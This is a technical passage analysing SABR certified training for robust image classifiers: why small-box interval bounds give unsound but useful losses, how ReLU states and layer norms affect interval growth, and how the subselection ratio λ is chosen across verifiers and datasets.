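For one of their main networks, trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Müller and colleagues gave up soundness even on the small box. They multiplied the output interval of every unstable ReLU by a shrinking coefficient of 0.8. For an input interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, this changes the output interval from [0, u] to [0, 0.8u]. A ReLU that is on for the whole box keeps its interval, and one that is off for the whole box still outputs zero.

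The true output can be as high as u, so the shrunk interval may exclude values that the unit takes. In the one-dimensional example with x* = 1, the first ReLU becomes unstable at τ = 0.25. Its highest output is 0.5, but shrinking lowers the upper end of its interval to 0.4, and the supposed upper bound on g falls from 0 to −0.2. This lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.60. But g is 0 at the attack point, which lies inside the box, so the adversarial loss there is still 0.69.

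Shrinking therefore breaks the ordering of the three losses. It also means that enlarging a box can lower the loss, even discontinuously, as happens at τ = 0.25. De Palma and colleagues' proof that the SABR loss rises continuously with λ covers ordinary IBP bounds but not shrunk ones.

Müller and colleagues introduced the coefficient to strengthen the effect of a small box, which keeps the intervals from growing as they pass through the network. De Palma and colleagues describe the effect as giving the attack more weight in the loss. The formula in the original paper changes only unstable ReLUs, whereas Mao and colleagues' benchmark paper applies the shrinking to every ReLU, and Kaulen and colleagues describe a multiplication before each activation. At λ = 0 the box is a single point, which has no unstable ReLUs, so the loss under the original formula is still exactly the adversarial loss.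 Shrinking at every ReLU would change the network's output even at a single point.

### How far from the truth is the loss?

Measuring how often the SABR loss is too low in practice requires the exact worst case, which is practical to compute only for small networks. Müller and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and one linear layer on MNIST at ε = 0.1. They trained one copy with IBP and another with SABR at λ = 0.1. For the first 100 test images, they used mixed-integer linear programming to compute the worst-case difference between a wrong class's score and the correct class's. This method describes the network exactly, using linear constraints for its layers and on-off variables for its ReLUs, and a solver searches for the optimum.

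They compared the exact values with three estimates:

- IBP on the whole ball
- SABR with its usual eight-step attack
- a PGD attack with 50 steps and three restarts for each wrong class

SABR can overestimate or underestimate the worst case, whereas IBP can only overestimate it and PGD can only underestimate it. In practice, SABR's estimates were often too low, but on average they were closer to the exact values than IBP's or PGD's. IBP was especially loose on the network trained with SABR.

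The ordering of the losses does not guarantee this result. It guarantees only that SABR falls short of the worst-case loss by no more than its own attack does, and the PGD attack in the comparison was considerably stronger. SABR could also have done worse than PGD by overestimating the worst-case loss, as it did in the two-pixel example, where the attack found the exact worst input and the box only added error. The evidence is limited to 100 images and one very small architecture. IBP's errors grow quickly with depth, so the gaps could be quite different in the seven-layer networks used for the main results.

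*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023), which introduced TAPS, made a similar comparison on the whole MNIST test set, again with a small network but with λ = 0.4. It reports a mean error six times smaller for SABR than for IBP. This probably overstates SABR's advantage somewhat, because its positive and negative errors partly cancel in the mean, while IBP's errors all have the same sign. TAPS reduced the mean error by another factor of five and had a much smaller spread.

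The closeness of SABR's loss to the true worst-case loss may not explain why it trains better networks, although both papers argue roughly that it does. De Palma and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 by setting aside a fifth of the training images and training networks with SABR and two related losses at several settings. Computing exact worst-case losses was infeasible for networks of this size, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each score difference, for 100 of the held-out images. This gives a sound upper bound that is usually much tighter than IBP's.

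The training loss closest to the branch-and-bound value did not generally produce the best network. For SABR at ε = 8/255, the closest match was at λ = 0.7, but λ = 0.4 gave the lowest sum of standard loss and branch-and-bound loss. Across the three losses, the best settings had training losses below the branch-and-bound values at 8/255 and above them at 2/255. The results at 2/255 are more conclusive because branch and bound that stops early can overestimate the worst-case loss but not underestimate it, so a training loss above its value must also be above the true worst case. At 8/255, a training loss below the branch-and-bound value might still be above the true worst case.

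So the loss's accuracy as an estimate of the worst-case loss explains at most part of why SABR works. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* still describes training between a lower and an upper bound as "an unsound but favourable solution", which fits both sets of experiments.

### The certificate does not depend on the training loss

The certified accuracies reported for SABR do not depend on the training loss being sound. Training only chooses the weights, and the verifier's proof does not depend on how they were chosen. The proof covers the finished network on the full ball and uses ordinary sound bounds, without any small boxes or shrinking. A poor training loss can produce a network that is not robust, or one that is robust but hard to verify, and in both cases the certified accuracy falls.

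A small change to the one-dimensional example shows this. Replace the constant −1 by −2.5, so that the true maximum of g is −0.5 and the network is robust. If the attack ends at x = 1 and τ is at most 0.75, the SABR loss is 0.20, although the true worst-case loss is 0.47. IBP on the whole ball gives an upper bound of 0.5 and proves nothing. A branch-and-bound verifier can split on the first ReLU:

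- For x ≤ 0.5, the first ReLU is off and the second term is at most 2, so g is at most −0.5.
- For x ≥ 0.5, the second ReLU is off and the first term is at most 1, so g is at most −1.5.

Both bounds are negative and the two cases cover the ball, so the network is provably robust, even though the training loss was less than half the true value. With the original constant of −1, the verifier would find the misclassified input x = −1 and not certify the network, no matter how low the SABR loss was.

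SABR lacks the certificate that IBP training provides whenever all the upper bounds are negative. In SABR training, negative bounds prove robustness only on the small box, and not even there if the method has shrunk the ReLU outputs.

Even a perfect attack on the loss would not change this when there are more than two classes. Suppose one input in the ball has a difference of −0.1 to each of the two wrong classes, and another has differences of 0.1 and −5. The network classifies the first input correctly with a loss of 1.03 and misclassifies the second with a loss of 0.75. An attack that maximizes the cross-entropy would end at the first input, and the bounds on a tiny box around it could all be negative. The SABR loss would then be a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the network would not be robust. Mao and colleagues illustrate the same effect in the TAPS paper, and it is why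 TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class.

Because the training loss doesn't certify robustness, comparing settings requires a separate verifier, which takes a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues consider it infeasible to run a complete verifier on every configuration they try, so they guide their search with a faster, incomplete verifier and use complete verification only for the final assessment.

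The verifier also leaves more images undecided for the SABR network than for the IBP network. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, strong attacks failed on 65.56% of the test images for the SABR network, and the verifier certified 63.61%. About 195 of the 10,000 images therefore had neither a proof nor an adversarial example. For the IBP network the figures were 56.10% and 55.99%, which leaves 11 images undecided. The increase in undecided images is small compared with the 762 additional images certified for the SABR network.

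A certificate may not hold for the deployed network, even if the network was trained on a sound loss. Verifiers analyse a network that computes with exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds. For instance, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or order of such operations. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed networks' outputs correctly. These were deliberate backdoors, so the result does not suggest that ordinary SABR networks misbehave in this way.

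## Why does a smaller box constrain the network less?

Müller and colleagues attribute SABR's accuracy to the width of the network's output box. The robust loss penalizes this width, which follows directly from its formula, and a small input box produces a narrow output box. They also argue that the output box shrinks faster than the input box, so propagating a tenth of the radius leaves less than a tenth of the regularization. This last claim relies on a theorem about a single layer, and the paper's measurements on trained networks only partly support it.

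### Accuracy and robustness in one loss

IBP returns an interval for each difference yᵢ − yₜ. Write mᵢ for the centre of this interval and rᵢ for its radius. The upper bound is then uᵢ = mᵢ + rᵢ, and the robust cross-entropy becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq t}e^{\,m_i+r_i}\Big)$$

Müller and colleagues call mᵢ the accuracy term and the radius rᵢ the robustness term. The accuracy term is roughly the difference the network computes at the centre of the input box, so lowering it means classifying that input correctly by a larger margin. The robustness term limits how much larger the difference can be at any other input in the box.

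To justify treating the loss as a sum of these two terms, they bound it by the highest uᵢ. With K classes,

$$u_{\max}\;<\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}}\;<\;u_{\max}+\ln K$$

The lower bound always holds because the sum inside the logarithm includes the exponential of u_max. The upper bound requires u_max to be positive. Then neither the 1 nor any of the K − 1 exponentials exceeds the largest exponential, so the total is less than K times that exponential. With two classes and u_max = −2, for example, the upper bound fails because the loss is 0.13 but the bound would be −1.31. Müller and colleagues apply the approximation to images with a positive u_max, since these dominate the total loss. Even for these images it is rough, because the two bounds are ln K apart, which is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on TinyImageNet.

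For the gradient, the split is exact whatever the sign of u_max. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}}=\sum_{i\neq t}p_i\,\big(\nabla_\theta m_i+\nabla_\theta r_i\big),\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\,u_i}}{1+\sum_{j\neq t}e^{\,u_j}}$$

Each training step therefore pushes the network towards both a better margin at the centre and a narrower output, with the same weight pᵢ on each. In a network with only linear layers, rᵢ and its gradient are proportional to the box radius τ. Reducing the radius to a tenth would then make the push towards narrower outputs a tenth as strong, relative to the accuracy term. So a smaller box constrains the network less even if output intervals grow only in proportion to input intervals.

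Accuracy and robustness generally conflict, according to Müller and colleagues, because a locally robust network must disregard high-frequency features of the image. Weakening the push towards robustness therefore shifts the balance towards accuracy.

The centre of the output box can differ slightly from the network's output at the centre of the input box. Linear layers map centre to centre, as do ReLUs that are on or off throughout the box, but an unstable ReLU, which switches between on and off within the box, shifts the centre up. For example, the input interval [−1, 3] has centre 1, which the ReLU maps to 1, but the output interval [0, 3] has centre 1.5. For an unstable ReLU with input centre c and input radius r, the output centre is (r − |c|)/2 above ReLU(c). Müller and colleagues neglect this shift because certifiably trained networks have few unstable ReLUs.

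The two-pixel example shows all of these quantities. It had ε = 0.1 and an attack point at (0.6, 0.43).

| λ | Difference at the box centre | Centre of the output interval | Radius of the output interval | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 0.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.4 | −1.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | −2.4 | −2.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

The second and third columns differ because one ReLU is unstable. That ReLU has a negative weight in the difference, so its upward shift lowers the centre of the output.

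λ also changes what the accuracy term measures. At λ = 1, the box is centred on the clean image, where the difference is −2.4, well below zero. With a small λ, the centre is at or near the attack point, where the difference is only −0.7. SABR's accuracy term therefore measures accuracy on an adversarial input, and part of the robustness requirement moves into this term as the radius shrinks.

In the table, the output radius falls slightly faster than λ. At λ = 0.2 it is 0.6, while a fifth of 3.7 would be 0.74. This is because the box also moves towards the attack point. A box of the same size centred on the clean image would have an output radius of 0.8, which is more than 0.74. Whether output intervals grow faster or slower than input intervals depends on which side of zero the ReLU inputs lie.

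### How intervals grow from layer to layer

For each output, a linear layer multiplies the radius of a box with equal sides by the sum of the absolute values of the weights in that output's row (the row's ℓ1 norm). This factor doesn't depend on the size of the box, so linear layers cannot make the radius grow faster than in proportion to τ.

Linear layers can, however, make the box grow exponentially with depth. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves this for orthogonal layers, which preserve all distances. For example, a layer that rotates the plane by 45 degrees turns a square into a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond has a radius √2 times as large. Eight such layers return every point to where it started, but IBP multiplies the radius by (√2)⁸ = 16. This growth with depth makes IBP loose on any box, whereas the argument about λ concerns growth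 with the size of the input box.

That kind of growth can be faster than proportional only because of the ReLUs. Let c be the centre of a ReLU's input interval and r its radius. The output radius is

$$\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } c\le -r \quad\text{(off throughout)}\\[2pt] \tfrac{1}{2}(c+r) & \text{if } -r<c<r \quad\text{(unstable)}\\[2pt] r & \text{if } c\ge r \quad\text{(on throughout)}\end{cases}$$

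When the input radius increases slightly, the output radius increases 0, ½ or 1 times as much, depending on the ReLU's state. Now suppose that all the intervals entering a layer have the same radius r, while their centres follow a distribution with density p. The mean output radius R(r) then has the slope

$$R'(r)=P(c>r)+\tfrac12\,P(-r<c<r)$$

As r increases further, ReLUs at both edges of the unstable range change state. Those with centres at −r were off and become unstable, which raises their slope from 0 to ½. Those with centres at r were on and become unstable, which lowers theirs from 1 to ½. The net effect is the second derivative:

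$$R''(r)=\tfrac12\,\big(p(-r)-p(r)\big)$$

If the distribution is symmetric around zero, the two changes cancel and R(r) = r/2 for every r. This is the assumption behind the factor of ½ that Shi and colleagues use for freshly initialized networks. Müller and colleagues observed that trained networks have more ReLUs off than on. They therefore assume that p(−z) > p(z) for every z > 0, which makes the second derivative positive. Their box growth theorem follows at once. For any two radii r' > r ≥ 0,

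$$R(r')\;>\;R(r)+(r'-r)\,R'(r)$$

Each tangent to the curve of R lies below the curve to the right of the point where they touch. Since R(0) = 0, the growth rate R(r)/r therefore rises with r. For tiny boxes, this rate equals the share of ReLUs that are on, and for huge boxes, in which every ReLU is unstable, it approaches ½.

Müller and colleagues solve one case exactly. The centres have density a between −l and 0 and density b between 0 and l, where l = 1/(a + b). For radii up to l this gives

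$$R(r)=\frac{a-b}{4}\,r^2+\frac{b}{a+b}\,r$$

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, four fifths of the ReLUs are off at their centre and l is 1. Up to r = 1, R(r) = 0.15r² + 0.2r. Beyond that, every ReLU is unstable and R(r) = 0.5r − 0.15.

| Input radius r | Mean output radius R(r) | Growth rate R(r)/r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0020 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.0215 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 4.85 | 0.49 |

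Increasing the input radius tenfold from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the output radius by 16. Increasing it from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the output radius by only 10.7, because few ReLUs change state. The output radius grows much faster than the input radius only when the input radius is comparable to the spread of the centres.

It is also limited, because in a single layer the growth rate can rise at most from the share of ReLUs that are on to ½, a factor of 2.5 in this example. The illustration in the original paper uses normally distributed centres with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, so only 2.3% of the ReLUs are on and the growth rate can rise by up to a factor of 22. The trained networks in the same paper have between 26% and 37% of their ReLUs on, so the factor for an average layer is at most about 1.9.

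The theorem covers one layer and assumes that all intervals entering that layer are equally wide and that their centres stay fixed as the box grows. Neither assumption holds deeper in the network, because linear layers produce intervals of different widths and unstable ReLUs shift the centres. Müller and colleagues conclude that growth through the whole network is exponential in depth and faster than proportional in the input radius. They reach this conclusion by multiplying the growth rates of successive layers, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

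Müller and colleagues observed growth that was exponential in the radius over the range of box sizes they tried. The theory does not imply this, and the growth could not stay exponential indefinitely. A ReLU never widens an interval, so the output radius is at most a fixed multiple of the input radius τ, obtained by passing τ through the absolute weights of all the layers.

### Loss against box size

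Müller and colleagues computed the IBP loss on boxes of increasing size around clean images, using CIFAR-10 networks trained for ε = 2/255. For the IBP-trained and SABR-trained networks, the loss grew roughly exponentially with box size. For an adversarially trained network, it grew only slightly faster than linearly. They attribute this slower growth to the network's many unstable ReLUs, especially in later layers. Once nearly every ReLU in a layer is unstable, the slope stays close to ½ and growth is linear.

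However, these curves show the cross-entropy loss, which is itself a curved function of the bounds. With two classes, a difference of −4 at the centre and an output radius of exactly 4λ, the loss is 0.018 at λ = 0, 0.127 at λ = 0.5 and 0.693 at λ = 1. It rises by a factor of 7 and then by a factor of 5.5, which looks almost exponential even though the radius grows linearly. When the bounds are far above zero, the loss nearly equals the highest bound and the curve straightens. An adversarially trained network has very loose IBP bounds, so its loss curve could be straighter for this reason alone. For the other two networks, the distortion is smaller than in the example because images with high losses dominate an average. Plotting the output radius instead of the loss would remove the distortion.

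The same experiment gives firmer evidence about the size of the robustness term. On the whole ball, the SABR network had a much higher IBP loss than the IBP network. But when Müller and colleagues evaluated each network at the box size used to train it (λ = 0.05 for SABR and λ = 1 for IBP), the SABR network had a much lower loss and a much smaller gap between its robust and standard losses. SABR training therefore left less width for the robustness term to penalize, and it also reached a lower standard loss.

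Repeating the calculation with the tighter DeepPoly bounds considerably reduced the SABR network's robust loss but did not reduce the IBP network's at all. So IBP training, unlike SABR training, had adapted the network to the point where a tighter method gave no improvement. This supports the claim that the small box constrains the network less, but it doesn't show whether ReLU growth or simple proportionality is responsible, since either would have this effect.

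### Which ReLUs are on, off or unstable?

ReLU states allow a more direct check of the theorem, because only unstable ReLUs can make the output radius grow nonlinearly with τ. If every ReLU keeps its state over the box, IBP multiplies each interval by constants, so the output radius is exactly proportional to τ. When Müller and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs on CIFAR-10, they also recorded how many were on or off, both at single inputs and over the whole ball at ε = 2/255. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula for R' to their counts.

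| Training | On at a single input | On over the whole ball | Off over the whole ball | Unstable | On + half of unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 25.6% | 73.2% | 1.18% | 26.2% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 34.3% | 62.0% | 3.67% | 36.1% |
| Adversarial | 36.5% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 65.5% | 48.0% |

The share "on" at a single input is the slope of R for a tiny box, and the last column is its slope for the whole ball. For the IBP network, the two slopes are equal to within rounding, so the mean radius in an average layer grows in proportion to the size of the box. For the SABR network, the slope rises by less than 1%. It clearly increases only for the adversarially trained network, whose loss curve was the straightest of the three.

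The IBP row shows why. Far more ReLUs are off than on, as the theorem assumes, but about as many become unstable from on as from off, roughly 0.6% of all ReLUs in each case. The asymmetry appears only among ReLUs whose inputs are too far from zero for the ball to make them unstable.

Averages over all layers could hide stronger effects. Intervals are usually wider in later layers, and a few wide, unstable intervals there may affect the output more than thousands of narrow ones near the input. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out faster-than-proportional growth in the trained networks, but it provides no evidence that the theorem's mechanism has a large effect. In their analysis of IBP training, Mao and colleagues treat networks as linear around each image because few ReLUs are unstable, and the mechanism disappears in a linear network.

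The counts fit the broader account of regularization. The SABR network has 37% more ReLUs on at a single input than the IBP network, and almost as many as the adversarially trained one. This is probably because IBP training tends to switch units off, as Shi and colleagues identified, and a smaller box should weaken that tendency. But then the ReLU states are partly a result of the box size, so they can't independently explain its effect. Networks trained without intervals can also have more ReLUs off than on. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found 35.8% of the ReLUs on in an ordinarily trained network, close to the figure for SABR.

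In their benchmark, Mao and colleagues repeated the count of unstable ReLUs with newly trained networks. Using IBP bounds, they counted 1.26% for IBP training and 2.82% for SABR, a little over a twofold difference, down from threefold. Their SABR network was trained with a larger ε, 3/255, which probably explains some of the change. They also ran 50 randomly perturbed copies of an image through each network to find ReLUs that actually switch, and found 0.97% for IBP and 1.37% for SABR. These are lower limits, because 50 samples can miss a switch, but they suggest that much of the SABR network's extra instability comes from loose intervals.

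The share of ReLUs that are on is a poor guide to whether a method over-regularizes. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, two later methods, TAPS and MTL-IBP, left fewer ReLUs on than IBP did but had better standard and certified accuracy. At ε = 0.3, they left more on than IBP did. Mao and colleagues found no consistent pattern across datasets.

### Growth rates of the trained layers

Müller and colleagues also computed the growth rates of the linear layers in the three kinds of network, after merging each batch normalization with the layer before it. The table gives the mean row-wise ℓ1 norm for each layer.

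| Layer | Adversarial | SABR | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Convolution 2 | 11.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| Convolution 4 | 20.9 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Convolution 5 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| Fully connected 1 | 30.6 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Fully connected 2 | 40.1 | 34.3 | 97.2 |

Training on boxes of either size greatly reduces growth in the first two layers, as expected if training penalizes width. In the last five layers, however, the IBP network has higher growth rates than the SABR network, and in four of them its rates are higher than even the adversarially trained network's. This contradicts a simple reading of the theory, in which the larger box used for IBP would always force lower growth. Multiplying the seven mean rates gives about 350 million for adversarial training, 19 million for IBP and 170,000 for SABR.

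These products greatly overstate how far intervals widen because they leave out the ReLUs. If a ReLU is off for the whole box, as nearly three quarters are in the IBP network, the row feeding it and the weights coming out of it have no effect on the output, however large they are. The scale of the last layer also matters little on its own, because doubling its weights and biases doubles the margins along with the radii. The IBP network can therefore have large norms and still have the lowest robust loss on the whole ball. The norms show where in the network training reduces growth, but they don't measure how strongly the box constrains the network.

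### Do the losses pull in the same direction?

If the robustness term competes with accuracy, a smaller box should bring the gradient of the robust loss closer to that of the ordinary loss. Müller and colleagues tested this with one SABR network (λ = 0.05) and one IBP network, again on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. For each network, they compared the gradient of its own robust loss with respect to the weights to the gradients of the cross-entropy on clean and on adversarial inputs. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients, averaged over the test set. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

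| Robust-loss gradient compared with | IBP | SABR |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on clean inputs | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Gradient on adversarial inputs | 0.80 | 0.91 |

For small steps, the cosine measures how much a plain gradient step lowers the clean loss, relative to the best step of the same length. It is about 81% for the SABR loss and 56% for the IBP loss, so more of each IBP step goes into something other than clean accuracy.

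*Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) had earlier analysed joint training on an adversarial loss and an IBP loss, treating steps where the two gradients agree (have a positive dot product) separately from steps where they conflict. By that standard, the average gradients agree in both of Müller and colleagues' networks, and SABR and IBP differ only in the degree of agreement.

SABR's gradient has a high cosine similarity with the adversarial gradient partly because λ = 0.05 is not far from λ = 0, which is adversarial training. The comparison on clean inputs is more informative because box position alone would favour IBP, whose box is centred on the clean image, while SABR's lies at or near the attack point. SABR's gradient is still much better aligned with the clean gradient than IBP's, which suggests that the width of the box matters more here than its position.

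The two networks have different weights, which may explain some of the difference in alignment. Computing both robust losses on the same network would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the weights. The experiment also compares only two box sizes, so it can't show whether the pull towards narrow outputs weakens in proportion to λ or faster. Mao and colleagues later varied λ and ε separately and found that the tightness of a trained network's IBP bounds depends mainly on their product, the radius of the box that training propagates.

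## How is the size of the box chosen?

No formula gives the best subselection ratio, λ. Müller and colleagues tuned it separately for each dataset and radius. They did not say what balance of standard and certified accuracy they were aiming for. Kaulen and colleagues find that most papers on certified training also leave this out.

| Dataset | ε | λ | Box radius τ = λε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
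| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.2/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.7 | 5.6/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.4 | 0.4/255 |

On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, SABR used a larger λ for the larger ball, so the box radius grew faster than ε. On CIFAR-10, the radius grew 28-fold, from 0.2/255 to 5.6/255, while ε quadrupled. A likely reason is that the verifier has to bound the network over the whole ball, and a larger ball makes more ReLUs unstable, so training must regularize the network more strongly to keep it verifiable.

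TinyImageNet doesn't fit this pattern. It has the smallest ε, yet its λ of 0.4 is four times the value for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Later searches suggest that 0.4 was far too high.

### The best ratio depends on the verifier

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1. They evaluated each on the first 1,000 test images with three verifiers: IBP, the tighter DeepPoly, and the complete verifier MN-BaB. They also attacked each network with 50 PGD steps and five restarts.

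Standard accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose as λ fell. At λ = 1, the three verifiers (IBP, DeepPoly and MN-BaB) certified nearly the same number of images. At smaller λ, the accuracy certified by IBP dropped quickly, even though training used IBP bounds. The accuracy certified by DeepPoly also fell, though more slowly, even as the networks became more accurate. Only the accuracy certified by MN-BaB rose at first, and it too fell once λ became too small. The pattern was the same at both radii. Mao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their benchmark on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

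Certified accuracy is a product of two shares, which explains why the verifiers disagree about the best λ:

$$C_V(\lambda)=R(\lambda)\cdot P_V(\lambda)$$

Here R is the share of test images on which the network is robust, and P_V is the share of those images for which verifier V finds a proof. R does not depend on the verifier. Lowering λ tends to raise R and lower P_V. Certified accuracy rises as long as R rises by a larger percentage than P_V falls. With a stronger verifier, P_V stays close to 1 down to smaller values of λ, so the best λ is smaller.

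Mao and colleagues give figures for two networks, one trained with IBP and one with SABR at λ = 0.1, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255:

| Evaluation | IBP-trained | SABR-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by IBP | 54.2% | 12.1% |
| Certified by CROWN-IBP | 54.6% | 44.8% |
| Certified by MN-BaB | 56.0% | 63.6% |
| Accuracy under attack | 56.1% | 65.6% |

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on R, and it is 17% higher for the SABR network in relative terms. Of the images that survive the attack on that network, MN-BaB certifies 97%, CROWN-IBP 68% and IBP 18%. Anyone who can afford only IBP or CROWN-IBP for verification would therefore do better with the IBP-trained network. (The two networks also differ in their training ε and in the weight of the ordinary loss, so λ isn't responsible for the whole difference.)

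The verifier matters less when λ is large. Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR with its original settings and verified the CIFAR-10 networks with CROWN, which is equivalent to DeepPoly. At 2/255, where λ is 0.1, CROWN certified 46.3%, compared with the 62.8% that Müller and colleagues reported with MN-BaB. At 8/255, where λ is 0.7, CROWN certified 34.5%, compared with 35.1% with MN-BaB.

Müller and colleagues also repeated the sweep with a narrower network, which had half as many filters in each convolutional layer and 216 instead of 512 units in the hidden fully connected layer. The differences between verifiers were larger, which they attribute to narrow networks being easier to over-regularize. IBP training makes most units inactive, which leaves a narrow network with fewer active ones. A smaller box should therefore restore more accuracy in a narrow network, but only a precise verifier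 can translate that gain into higher certified accuracy.

### Other settings that shift the balance

The best λ also depends on several other settings that make a network more accurate or easier to verify.

The size of the box depends partly on the training radius, which can be larger than the test radius ε. If the training radius is fε, the box radius becomes λfε, and the attack can also move the box further from the clean image. In a coordinate where the attack reaches the edge of the training ball, the box covers distances from (1 − 2λ)fε to fε. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues trained at 3/255 with λ = 0.1, so in such a coordinate the box runs from 2.4/255 to 3/255, entirely outside the test ball. The network therefore has to classify inputs outside the test ball correctly, which should leave the verifier some margin on the inputs inside it.

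Kaulen and colleagues let the attack search a larger radius than the rest of the training step uses, which they say puts more emphasis on the adversarial loss, much as ReLU shrinking does. The strength of the attack should matter most when λ is small, because the centre of the box can move at most (1 − λ)ε from the clean image. This limit is 95% of ε at λ = 0.05 and 30% at λ = 0.7. From λ = 0.5 upwards, the box contains the clean image wherever the attack ends, and at λ = 0.7 all possible boxes share a central region of radius 0.4ε. The 2.8-point loss that Müller and colleagues measured with a one-step attack at λ = 0.05 may therefore be smaller at larger λ.

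The ℓ1 penalty narrows intervals at any box size. Müller and colleagues set its coefficient to 10⁻⁵ on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and to 10⁻⁶ elsewhere, except on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where they used no penalty. Mao and colleagues' tests with IBP training support this exception. At 8/255, a coefficient of 10⁻⁶ lowered certified accuracy from 35.3% to 34.4%. On TinyImageNet, a coefficient of 10⁻⁵ raised certified accuracy from 19.0% to 19.8% and standard accuracy from 25.7% to 26.8%.

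λ cannot correct an uneven distribution of regularization across layers. As long as few ReLUs change state, a smaller box reduces the interval radii in every layer by about the same factor. But intervals widen exponentially with depth, so *TAPS* argues that any single box size is a compromise between regularizing the early layers too little and the later layers too much. Its variant STAPS uses intervals only in the first part of the network and so weakens regularization in the later layers. Mao and colleagues' best settings for STAPS have a larger λ than for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (0.9 against 0.7) and on TinyImageNet (0.6 against 0.4), and the same λ in the other three settings. This is what one would expect if weaker regularization in the later layers leaves room for a larger box.

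### What later searches chose

For their benchmark, Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published values of the ratio λ. If a network had a large gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, they raised λ in steps of 0.1 until performance stopped improving consistently. The ratio changed in only one of the five settings, from 0.6 to 0.8 on MNIST at ε = 0.3. In two others, the box radius grew because they trained with a larger ε, doubling to 0.08 on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and rising to 0.3/255 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

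This rule can raise λ but never lower it, so it can't correct a published value that was too high. The value for TinyImageNet looks too high. With λ = 0.4, the SABR network reached 21.16% accuracy under attack and 20.96% certified accuracy. Making the network easier to verify could have raised certified accuracy by at most 0.2 points unless the network also became more robust, and in Müller and colleagues' sweep, a smaller λ raised accuracy under attack.

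Kaulen and colleagues searched much more widely. For each method and setting, they ran an automatic optimizer three times with 100 trials each, varying all training settings together to find the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. They then used a method called fANOVA to estimate each training setting's importance, meaning the share of the variation in predicted performance due to it.

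For SABR, λ was highly important for both standard and certified accuracy on every benchmark. The number of attack steps, the attack radius and the training ε also had a strong influence. Two features of the search's design may have made λ look more important than it is. The optimizer could vary λ between 0.001 and 0.5, a 500-fold range, but the training ε only between one and two times the test ε. The certified accuracies also came from incomplete verifiers, which certify fewer images relative to complete verifiers as λ falls.

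For each benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues list three of the best SABR configurations: the one with the highest standard accuracy, the one with the highest certified accuracy, and one in between. The last column of the table is λ times the training ε.

| Setting | Configuration | λ | Training ε / test ε | Attack radius factor | Attack steps | Box radius τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Highest standard | 0.012 | 1.14 | 2.64 | 6 | 0.027/255 |
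| | Middle | 0.012 | 1.55 | 2.85 | 4 | 0.037/255 |
| | Highest certified | 0.029 | 1.53 | 2.93 | 4 | 0.089/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Highest standard | 0.305 | 1.46 | 2.71 | 1 | 3.6/255 |
| | Middle | 0.336 | 1.48 | 2.74 | 1 | 4.0/255 |
| | Highest certified | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 5 | 4.0/255 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Highest standard | 0.001 | 1.46 | 1.78 | 2 | 0.0015/255 |
| | Middle | 0.001 | 1.27 | 2.29 | 5 | 0.0013/255 |
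| | Highest certified | 0.002 | 1.78 | 2.72 | 8 | 0.0036/255 |

In each setting, the configuration with the highest certified accuracy has the largest λ. Across settings, λ now always rises with ε. The largest change from the original values is on TinyImageNet, where the boxes are more than 100 times narrower than the original 0.4/255 and both accuracies are well above the original ones. The change in λ may not explain all of this improvement, because the search changed many hyperparameters at once.

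Even at a ratio of 0.001, SABR can differ from adversarial training because a tiny box can produce a wide output interval. In the original paper's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the mean growth rates of the linear layers multiply to about 350 million. If each of the six ReLU layers reduces the average radius to 36.5%, the share of ReLUs that are on, intervals widen by a factor of roughly 800,000. A box of radius 0.001/255 would then give an output radius of about 3, which is enough to affect the loss. Training can reduce this width, so even a very small box regularizes a network that has wide intervals.

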